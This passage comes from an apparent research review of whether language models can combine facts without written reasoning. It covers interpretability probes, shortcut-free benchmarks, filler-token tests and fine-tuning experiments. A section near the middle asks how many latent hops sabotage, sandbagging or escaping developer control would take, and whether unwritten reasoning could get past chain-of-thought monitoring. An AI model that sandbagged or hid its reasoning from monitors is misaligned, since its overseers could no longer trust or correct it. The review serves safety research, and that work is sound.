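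This suggests that the lower layers identify the performer as Lennon, the middle layers carry this to the last word, and the upper layers retrieve his spouse. If so, the second hop fails when only the lower layers hold the fact about his spouse.

The timings only modestly support this explanation. In three of the six models, the bridge entity appeared more than one layer later in failed queries than in correct ones. In two others, it appeared slightly earlier. So the researchers tested the explanation directly with back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, reran the prompt, and inserted the state into an earlier layer at the same position. The layers in between could then process it again. A looped transformer similarly reprocesses its hidden states by design.

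Back-patching produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the position. For Llama 3 70B, the figure was about 57% at either position. The models therefore often had the necessary knowledge and the ability to combine it, but did not do so in an ordinary forward pass.

However, the researchers counted a query as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some repairs may be luck, and achieving these rates requires knowing the answers. Queries that the model already answered correctly stayed at 100% under the same generous rule, so this doesn't show that back-patching is harmless to them. Biran and colleagues say back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because only some of the patches work.

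A newer experiment, in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), tests the timing without searching for a pair that happens to work. Shi gave two models from Alibaba's Qwen family questions in which a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person, replaced the name of the bridge entity. At the end of the description, Shi inserted the hidden state that the model has when it reads the entity's name in a neutral sentence. Inserting it early, at layers 2 to 10 in one model and 6 to 12 in the other, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question named the entity. Inserting it at late layers failed. This is good evidence that a model can identify the bridge entity too late to use it, though it doesn't show that this causes most failures in ordinary use.

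Two papers offer other explanations, under which a model could fail even if the bridge entity appears early enough. *Back Attention*, by Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, traces many failures to a later stage, when the model extracts the requested attribute and conflicting signals favour different answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* studies a model trained on controlled facts and links success to whether the bridge entity has a similar internal representation in different contexts.

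### Whether hops follow the order of the layers

If a model works through a chain of facts one at a time, each bridge entity should appear at a lower layer than the answer that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, argue that this pattern breaks down on longer questions. They used MQuAKE, a dataset of two-, three- and four-hop questions, with Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. As Biran and colleagues had done, they used Patchscopes to look for entities at the end of the starting entity and at the last token of the question. These are the average layers at which the first bridge entity and the answer appeared in questions the models got right:

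| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the starting entity | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-hop questions, Llama 3's answer appeared at an earlier layer than even the first bridge entity, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. Information cannot move back to an earlier layer, so an answer really present at layer 4 cannot depend on a bridge entity the model computes at layer 5.

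But this is the only one of the six rows in which the answer comes first. On three-hop questions, both models' answers came after the first bridge entity but before the second. GPT-J's four-hop answers came well after the first bridge entity on average, but that average is based on at most 42 questions.

The results for individual questions are stronger. Among the Llama 3 questions where both the answer and the first bridge entity appeared, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases. The main text's claim that two-hop questions show no inversion is therefore true only of the averages.

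The main doubt concerns the lowest layers, where Patchscopes is noisy. Liu and colleagues warn that its output there may name a common entity, such as a country, that happens to be the answer. They repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. Llama 3's four-hop answers still came first, but in one version the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to less than 0.2. The end of a question can also narrow down the answer without the model linking any facts. For example, a question that asks for a continent has only a few possible answers.

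In place of a strict sequence, Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls many related facts at once in its lower layers, and that attention in the upper layers then picks out the relevant ones. The model may recall the answer directly from the words near the end of the question, without first working out every bridge entity. They write the probability of an answer as a sum over possible routes:

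P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

One view is that a model can answer a multi-hop question either by working through the bridge entities in order or by recalling the answer directly. On this view, researchers see the bridge entities appear in sequence in the hidden states when the first route dominates.

To test which positions matter, they disturbed the starting entity with random noise, saved the resulting activations, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing the lower layers at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the correct answer more than disturbing them at the starting entity did. In Llama 3, the starting entity mattered much more. Direct recall therefore seems to have more influence in GPT-J, the weaker model, and the evidence for it is weakest in Llama 3, which shows the clearest inversion.

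Liu and colleagues also suggest that back-patching, which feeds a later state into a lower layer, might strengthen the model's early recall of the answer instead of giving it time to finish the second hop. Back-patching alone cannot show which explanation is right. Shi's experiment is harder to explain this way, because the inserted state came from a neutral sentence about the bridge entity and contained nothing about the question.

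### Does this conflict with the Dallas graph?

The "inversion" finding conflicts with the Dallas graph less than its name suggests. The graph covers a two-hop question, where the bridge entity usually comes first, and it already includes a direct edge from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. The new evidence mainly counts against assuming the same order in questions with three or four hops.

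The order in which entities become readable is also a poor guide to what the model uses. *MicroLens* shows this in Gemma-3-4B-it with questions about capitals. It relies partly on the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that accounts for how a change at one layer typically affects the final output. At the name of the US city, the state was readable from about layer 7 with the Jacobian lens, but only from about layer 22 with the logit lens. A study that used only the logit lens could have concluded that the state appears very late.

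At the last token, the state became readable before the capital in 92% of the US questions. For cities elsewhere in the world, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of questions, which looks like a memorized shortcut from city to capital. Yet the answers to these questions still depended on the country. When the researchers replaced the country at the city's name, the model gave the new country's capital in 98% of cases. Replacing the state in the US questions produced the new state's capital in 92% of cases.

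These experiments used only the 25 US and 30 world questions that one small model answered correctly, so the percentages may not hold for other questions or models. The experiments do show that an apparent inversion at the last token is compatible with two-step reasoning, because the model may have used the bridge entity at an earlier position.

Some questions may have no detectable bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens on a range of two-step tasks in the 3B version of Llama 3. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the opposite appeared clearly in English first, but the director did not appear when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director. Of all the examples, 82% showed either a strong trace of an intermediate value or almost none, and the strength of the trace was only weakly related to accuracy.

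They also found that the trace tended to be weak when a single fixed shift could turn the model's vector for the input into its vector for the answer. This suggests training had made some two-step relations into one-step relations for the model. A missing trace is weaker evidence than a visible one, since the logit lens can miss information, but a second method gave similar results.

### Present in the state or used by the model

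Correctly reading an entity from a hidden state shows that the information is present, but it can mislead about what the model will answer. Among the queries that models answered incorrectly in Biran and colleagues' study, Patchscopes recovered the right answer from the last token in 33% to 65% of cases. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the final layer's hidden states in trials where the model had chosen the wrong value. In one test, the probe identified the correct value 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

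*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two reasons why a successful probe may reveal little about what a model does. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest, and later layers may never use the property. The first problem is smaller for the logit lens because it has no classifier to train, but the second remains. This also matters for safety tools such as truthfulness probes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features most closely aligned with such a probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

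Hidden states can also affect a model's output without being easy to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching some middle-layer states changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from those states. A search for readable intermediate steps would have missed them.

Patching comes closer than probing to showing that a model uses the intermediate answer, but the result depends on what researchers copy. *MicroLens* copied whole hidden states from a question about Oakland into the Dallas question. Up to layer 24, the answer changed only when the copied state was the one at the city's name, and from layer 25 only when it was the one at the last token. By layer 25, the last token's hidden state may already contain the final answer, so copying it is weak evidence that the model used Texas. When *MicroLens*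 replaced only the part of the last token's hidden state that represents Texas, the model named the new US state's capital in at most 8% of cases.

The researchers conclude that the model gets the capital from the copy of Texas at "Dallas" and not from the later copy. That is plausible, but a failed replacement is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the direction they edited may not have been the one the later layers use.

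Patching one place at a time can also miss effects that depend on two places together. If either of two states is enough to produce the answer, replacing one leaves the answer unchanged, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single patches can miss in a class of idealized models where the places interact. For one kind of connection, they could not detect 30% of the possible dimensions of variation with two places, and 71% with five. A chain of several hops spread over many tokens has more places that could interact.

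When a model reasons in writing, finding an answer in its hidden states likewise doesn't show that the model uses it. In another *MicroLens* experiment, Gemma answered 400 questions step by step, and the researchers searched its hidden states from before the first word of reasoning. The Jacobian lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in those states for 43% of the two-fact questions Gemma got right. The figure was 63% for questions that required several deductions or updates in a row, but only 5% for puzzles about putting objects in order, which was lower than the figure for a plausible wrong answer.

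On the ordering puzzles, the model seems to have needed the steps it wrote. On the others, it may have worked out the answer in advance and then written reasoning that made no difference, or it may have made an early guess and then tested it in the written steps. The researchers did not edit the early answers to see whether the reasoning or the final answer would change, so their results do not show which of these happened.

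## Question-and-answer tests that rule out guessing and memorization

Outside researchers usually can't examine the hidden states of Claude, GPT or Gemini models, but they can ask questions, forbid written steps and check the answers. Choosing the questions is difficult because a model may get the right answer in an easier way than combining two facts.

"Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is a poor test of latent multi-hop reasoning because a model could reach "United States" through either of two shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang and colleagues call the association between Johansson's name and the answer a subject-object shortcut, and the association between the phrase "the country of" and the answer a relation-object shortcut.

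Older tests contain many questions like this. Yang and colleagues checked Compositional Celebrities, a dataset by Press and colleagues, against Dolma, a public corpus of training text. At least one document mentioned both the celebrity and the answer for 85% of the questions overall and 100% of those about the capital of a celebrity's country. A right answer to such a question can't rule out the shortcut, though a shared document doesn't prove that the model took it.

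Some shortcuts don't depend on names. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that do arithmetic as if the order of the numbers didn't matter, which gives the right answer for addition but not for subtraction.

### Counting only the facts a model knows

A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because the model may never have learned one of the facts. Researchers therefore ask about each fact separately and score the model only on the two-hop questions for which it knows both. Yang and colleagues call this score latent composability:

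latent composability = N(both facts known and two-hop answer correct) / N(both facts known)

Here N is the number of questions that meet the condition. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions whose answers are countries, and a model knows both facts for 400 of them. The other 600 are excluded, so N is 400. If the model answers 80 of the 400 correctly, its latent composability is 80/400, or 20%.

Now suppose the answer to 40 of the 400 questions is "United States", and the model says "United States" whenever it can't work out the answer. It will get all 40 right whether or not it combines any facts. The other 40 correct answers come from the remaining 360 questions, where that guess always fails. The model therefore combines the facts only 40/360 of the time, or 11%, and guessing has nearly doubled its score. In general, if a model combines the facts on a share c of questions and guesses on the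 rest with success rate g, then

score = c + (1 − c) × g

With c = 0.11 and g = 0.10, this gives the 20% in the example.

To remove lucky guesses, Yang and colleagues ask the question again without the starting entity, replacing Scarlett Johansson's name with "the person". If the model answers both versions correctly, they drop the question. In the example, this removes the 40 "United States" questions and leaves the correct 11%. They also drop any response that names the bridge entity first, such as "1984, United States", because the model has written down the intermediate step.

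A model that knows both facts can still answer a two-hop question through a subject-object shortcut. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small open models on 20 two-hop questions. One of them, Gemma-3-1B, knew all 40 single facts but answered only 11 of the two-hop questions (55%) correctly. A typical mistake was to answer with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Even the 55% may overestimate how often the model combines facts. One of the 20 chains leads from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, and a model can associate the tower with Paris without using France.

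### Searching billions of documents for shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset to exclude such associations. They combined facts from Wikidata, a public database, into about 100,000 two-hop questions. One type asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. Another asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born.

They left out questions where a different fact about the starting entity leads to the same answer. This rule excludes the Johansson question, because she was born in the country that hosted the Games. They also left out names that give away the bridge entity, such as the University of Washington. To catch less obvious cases, they asked two language models to guess the country from the name alone.

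The researchers then searched six public training corpora with about 4.8 billion different documents. They dropped every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document under any of their known names. About 32,000 questions remained, most of them with a year as the bridge entity. After thinning out the year questions, they had 7,232 questions in total.

They tested 41 models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best. The table gives their latent composability.

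| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores of about 8% mostly reflect the year questions, which make up 96% of the dataset. The search removed most of the country questions because people and universities often appear in the same documents as facts about their countries. On a dataset of mainly country questions, the same models would have appeared very good at latent reasoning. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each type of question separately.

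GPT-4o's score on the whole dataset rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its steps, so the model could understand the questions and combine the facts. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step internally and to use the person's birth year was not enough, and it still scored only 6.1%. When it failed with written steps, it had written the wrong bridge entity in 96% of cases. This suggests that writing the correct year is most of what the model needs.

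The high scores on country questions could mean that the document search missed some shortcuts. To check, Yang and colleagues repeated the search with Google, which they estimate covers about 400 billion documents. Among the five models with enough questions left to score, latent composability fell by an average of only 3% relative to its previous value. Direct associations in published text are therefore unlikely to explain the high scores. A stronger model might still guess a country from a name when the two smaller models could not, but it would skip only the first hop, because it would still have to recall the anthem.

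Yang and colleagues speculate that models may learn to combine facts about countries because training data combines them more often. Using Patchscopes on the hidden states of Mistral 7B, a small open model, they recovered the bridge entity more often for country questions than for year questions, which fits the difference in scores.

When Yang and colleagues built a similar dataset without the controls for guessing and memorization and counted every correct answer, average latent composability was about three times as high.

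The researchers could rule out memorized pairings directly for one model, OLMo 7B, because its developers published its training text in the order the model saw it, along with 557 versions saved during training. The researchers found 110 questions where the starting entity and answer never appeared together in a training sequence, the model knew both facts at some point, and it was unlikely to be guessing. OLMo answered 13 of these correctly at some point, 12 of them only after learning both facts.

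For example, OLMo learned to name the national anthem of the country where the Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located, although no training sequence had mentioned the university and the anthem together. The figure of 13 out of 110 counts a success at any of 557 versions of the model, so it overstates how often the finished model could do this. But OLMo learned the answers in the order we would expect from two-hop reasoning, and even a small model seems to manage such reasoning occasionally.

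### Newer models and longer chains

Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested newer ones on questions with up to four hops.

Most of the questions start from a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which someone died, or the number of representatives a US state has in Congress. That number is then used to look up a second fact, such as which element has that atomic number, which state was that number in the order of joining the union, or who won an award in the year 1900 plus that number. One two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall that the atomic number is 43 and then who won in 1943. A three-hop question might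 also ask on what day of the month the winner was born.

Greenblatt relied on arbitrary pairings instead of searching training text for documents that mention both items. For example, text about technetium is unlikely to mention the 1943 chemistry prize. Each question template has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and Greenblatt applied the same limit to the intermediate answers. The dataset also avoids phrases like "the 17th US president", which so often introduces Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him.

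Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. So when it failed without written steps, it nearly always knew the facts but didn't combine them. Older models may also have failed because they never learned some of the facts.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Guessing can give almost 5%, so among these three models, only Gemini's three-hop score is strong evidence of three-hop reasoning.

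Gemini's score drops more sharply at four hops than a constant success rate per hop would predict. If each additional hop succeeded 60% of the time, the model would get 36% on three hops, close to the actual 34%, and about 22% on four. Its actual four-hop score was barely better than guessing. A model that runs out of layers would show a sudden drop like this, but the four-hop questions also use different combinations of facts, so the drop alone doesn't establish the cause.

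These results are only roughly comparable with those of the earlier test because the questions differ. But GPT-4's 9.7% on Greenblatt's questions, many of which have a year as the intermediate answer, is not far from the roughly 6% that the best models of 2024 scored on the year questions in SOCRATES. Newer models therefore seem to have improved on a type of question that older ones almost always failed.

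The improvement was uneven, and Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Asked why, Greenblatt suggested that Opus 4.5 may be a smaller model, since it costs a third as much.

The biggest doubt is whether Gemini 3 Pro reasoned in writing without Greenblatt seeing it. Google provides no way to turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer, which usually made the model continue without reasoning, and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. This check would miss any reasoning that OpenRouter, the service Greenblatt used to access the model, failed to return.

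Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden written reasoning significantly inflated Gemini's scores at a little under 10%. Such reasoning should have helped with four-hop questions too, yet Gemini scored near chance on them. Greenblatt also limited responses to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and found that a much higher limit barely changed the results. The unusual setup could also have lowered Gemini's scores. Opus 4's results don't depend on this workaround, so its 31% on two-hop questions is safer evidence, though of a weaker ability.

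The questions also come from a small set of templates, nearly all involving numbers, and each model's two-hop success rate depends on the subject. On a subset of facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's rate rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini's rate fell because it is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the subset left out.

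### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens helped Gemini and Opus 4 reach the scores above. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The table compares scores with and without this filler.

| Model | Hops | No filler | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

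Because Greenblatt wrote the filler, the models could not have hidden a message in it. The gain must come from the extra computation, which is evidence that both the number of positions and the number of layers limit these models. Greenblatt treats the scores with filler as more relevant to safety, because a model doing a real task will usually have plenty of other tokens to compute on.

Repeating the question several times helps about as much as filler. Among the models Greenblatt plotted, two-hop scores rose smoothly with the number of filler tokens or repeats. On separate questions asking for the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5's score rose from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt included the question five times instead of once, with no worked examples in either case. Greenblatt doesn't know why repeats can substitute for examples.

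Filler also helps GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, on some tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra solved 77% of a set of competition math problems without written reasoning or filler. Ten filler tokens added about 2 percentage points, 100 added about 10, and 500 added about 12. Using 1,000 brought no further improvement.

However, ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by about 14 points on 106 numerical-answer questions about strategic scheming. Extra positions therefore don't help with every task, and irrelevant text may sometimes distract a model.

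### When the prompt contains the facts

A model can follow a chain of facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, such as a list of years with the physics Nobel winner for each. With the question and tables repeated, the model correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It only had to find an entry in one table and match it to an entry in the next, without recalling any facts.

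Most of the difficulty in the original test therefore comes from recalling facts in sequence, not from following the structure of the question. Recalling independent facts is also easier than recalling facts in a chain. When Greenblatt asked models to add up the answers to several unrelated questions, they did better than on chains with the same number of facts. With six numbers to add and a median total of 288, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time.

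Small models can struggle even when the prompt contains the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of public text, did not reliably do better. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt. The contrast with Opus 4.5 suggests that this ability depends heavily on scale, training or both, so results from small open models may badly underestimate what a frontier model can do.

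Supplying the facts doesn't rule out shortcuts. *REALHOP* (2026) points out that a model may recall the answer from training, find a shorter path that the question's writer missed, or pick up on a superficial cue. Researchers can test for this by deleting the evidence for one hop. If the model still gives the right answer, it didn't need that evidence. They can't easily do this when a model recalls its facts from training, because they would have to delete a fact from its weights.

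### Leo Gao's forecast

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. To make this testable, Gao set up questions on the prediction market Manifold. One, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought by 2026?*, was about whether a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Leonhard Euler died. The model had to be recognizable as a transformer, so that a success would come from scale and training rather than a new design.

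Greenblatt ran this question 128 times each on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both answered correctly every time. But the question needs only two independent facts and an addition. In a harder version, the models had to name the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. This adds a lookup after the sum. Gemini got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 always got it wrong.

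Greenblatt then wrote sets of similar questions, so the result would not depend on a single example. When the answer was a sum, Gemini scored 89.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. When the models had to turn the sum into the name of an element, their scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%.

Greenblatt concludes that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both of Gao's markets should resolve as "yes". That is fair for the easier question. For the harder one, the evidence comes from Gemini, which may have reasoned before answering. Greenblatt also gave Gemini 20 worked examples before most questions, which the market was probably not meant to allow. On the harder question, though, starting the answer in a different way prevented reasoning without these examples.

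### GPT-6 Astra

Newer models can follow longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani (2026) described a September 2026 comparison of Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts. Subramani told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every response.

Four of the prompts start from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each prompt describes the capital less directly than the one before, which adds a step.

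| How the prompt describes the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra was never worse than Sol on any of the 24 prompts. Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training.

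Each percentage comes from asking the same question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how consistently a model answers that question, not how well it answers such questions in general. Subramani picked the examples in the table because they were instructive, and Sol did badly on all of them.

Guessing is harder to rule out here than in Greenblatt's dataset. Few surnames have more than a dozen letters, so only about ten elements are plausible answers, and only a few capitals lie on the Danube. Astra got only four of 20 answers right (20%) on the longest chain. Its 100% on the Belgrade question and 70% on the Danube question are much harder to explain by guessing, and they show Astra doing something Sol mostly could not.

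*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a larger test, a lookup task of 1,000 questions with up to ten hops. Astra answered all of them correctly, while GPT-5.5 got 63%. The word "lookup" suggests that the prompt supplies the facts, as in Greenblatt's tables. If so, the result shows that Astra can follow a chain of up to ten given facts, but not that it can recall ten facts in sequence from memory.

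Astra's looped design may partly explain its improvement, since running layers more than once could give it more chances to retrieve a fact. But Astra and Sol probably differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of looping.

### How many hops would misbehaviour take?

A reader of Greenblatt's post asked why a model planning sabotage would need to combine facts it had never seen together. Greenblatt replied that the facts such a model needed would be much more closely associated than those in the test, and that it isn't clear how many hops would correspond to reasoning about how to deceive people.

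Researchers remove shortcuts to find out whether a model can combine facts, but a misbehaving model can use any shortcut it has. If its training text often discussed reviewers who look only at test results alongside programmers who edit the tests, it could connect the two ideas without working through the steps between them. A low score on shortcut-free questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would need to write down its reasoning to misbehave.

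Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, takes zero to three hops. Sandbagging that people could not detect even with many techniques would take more hops, and escaping a developer's control would take many. If the first guess is right, models can already do enough latent reasoning for simple sandbagging.

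## Training experiments with controlled facts

Tests on real people and places can't fully rule out that the model memorized the answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts and writing the training text themselves, which also lets them control whether two facts ever appear in the same document and whether the model practices combining a particular fact with others. Differences in that practice explain much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

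### Two invented facts in separate documents

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans fine-tuned four already trained models on facts about fictional couples. The paper's original title was *The Two-Hop Curse*, and other researchers still use that name for the failure it describes.

The dataset has 693 chains of two facts, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. For 450 of the chains, the models trained on both single facts and on the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps, so that they could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models trained only on the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 paraphrases of each question, the training set had 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

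All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) learned the single facts. They did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they could not.

A model can improve at a task before it starts getting answers right, by giving the correct answer a higher probability. The researchers found no such improvement in the two open models, which gave the correct cities about the same probability as cities picked at random from the other answers.

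### Facts that appear together

When both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some of the held-out questions without writing out its reasoning. It did about as well when sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies separated the two facts. Adding facts about three other couples lowered its accuracy, and adding facts about ten lowered it to chance.

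This may not be two-step reasoning. If Russ and Showing always share a document, the model can learn to associate them directly, without using Hay. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the authors' post about *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and one author sympathized with the view that this setup "probably doesn't count as true reasoning". The reader then repeated the version with three other couples and got about 25%, compared with about 5% in the paper. The reader took this as a sign of real two-hop reasoning, but the difference also shows how much the result varies between training runs.

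Separate documents can also end up next to each other in training, because developers pack several into one sequence to save computing time. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this packing in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*. They trained small open models further on Wikipedia articles, either one at a time or in groups drawn from the articles listed for a multi-hop question. On one set of questions, packing four articles together raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 58.6% to 64.6%, and packing two raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 64.3% to 72.3%.

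Most of the gain disappeared when the model could not attend from one article to another. When the same articles stayed together in the same order throughout training, Gemma did slightly worse than with no packing. So the benefit came from letting the model attend across a changing set of related articles.

But "latent" in this paper means that the models had to answer from memory. They still wrote out the articles they remembered before answering. The results show that packing helps a model recall the right documents, which is useful for multi-hop questions, but they don't show that it helps a model combine facts without writing.

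### Facts in the prompt, and the effect of scale

Balesni and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, putting the facts in the prompt mixed with facts about ten other couples. The model again beat chance on this easier task.

Even this ability can appear late in training. The birth-year test described earlier comes from a *Physics of Language Models* study in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of web text. Models trained on one trillion tokens were at least 99% accurate when a short prompt stated a person's birth year directly. But when the prompt said only that the person was born in the same year as someone else, all of these models except the 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed within five points of guessing. The prompt was only about 100 tokens long, so the extra hop caused the difficulty.

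Model size may matter less here than the content of the training text. Allen-Zhu reports that a transformer with under 100 million parameters can learn multi-hop retrieval almost perfectly from data designed to teach it, and recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining. Following this advice would also train the model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Much larger open models can already combine facts without writing out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. The prompt gave them a chain of facts under invented names, along with 16 decoy chains. The models followed chains of up to three hops at least 94% of the time. When they had to recall real facts instead, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, although they could recall each fact individually.

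Performance also depends on how a problem is presented. On artificial graphs, the same three models could nearly always name a neighbour of the starting point, but they named a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Still, the high scores on chains of facts in the prompt are the most relevant to monitoring, because a coding agent can usually find the facts it needs in its instructions and files.

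### One invented fact and one natural fact

In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. They then asked who created that language, relying on the model's existing knowledge that Martin Odersky created Scala. They made 17 sets of about 20 such facts and asked 63 kinds of question about them.

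The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. It correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out steps. If a correct answer required knowing both facts, its maximum possible score was about 64%, so it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it knew.

This is strong evidence that the model can combine facts, because no earlier text could have linked Nadia to Odersky. Some of the invented names may make an answer slightly easier to guess. In another of the paper's examples, Nadia's country of birth is Finland, and Virtanen is a Finnish surname. But the model couldn't infer someone's favourite programming language from a surname.

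Balesni and colleagues warn against treating either result as the general case. Scores on natural facts alone might overestimate latent reasoning, because the model may have read both facts in the same document. But someone who looked only at the failure with two invented facts might conclude that models have to write their reasoning down, and trust monitoring too much. Preliminary tests suggested that the contrast did not come from the learning rate, the amount of repetition or the use of paraphrases. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on natural two-hop questions, which makes the complete failure on two invented facts even more puzzling.

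### Which layers hold the second fact

The layer-order problem described earlier is one possible explanation. The layers that hold Hay's birthplace may come before the point where the model identifies Hay as Russ's spouse.

Balesni and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. First, if facts were spread evenly across the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and the models would score around 50% instead of at chance. Second, Llama 3 8B still failed when the researchers forced the right order by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second. In a separate attempt, they trained layer 10 to represent the bridge entity, which worked for the couples in the training questions but not for new ones.

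*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* offers a fuller explanation. The researchers trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities. They used 38,000 of these, the practised facts, to build 273,600 two-hop training examples. The model saw the other 2,000, the unpractised facts, only on their own, so it had no practice at combining them.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
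|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | about 0% | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | about 0% | 84% |

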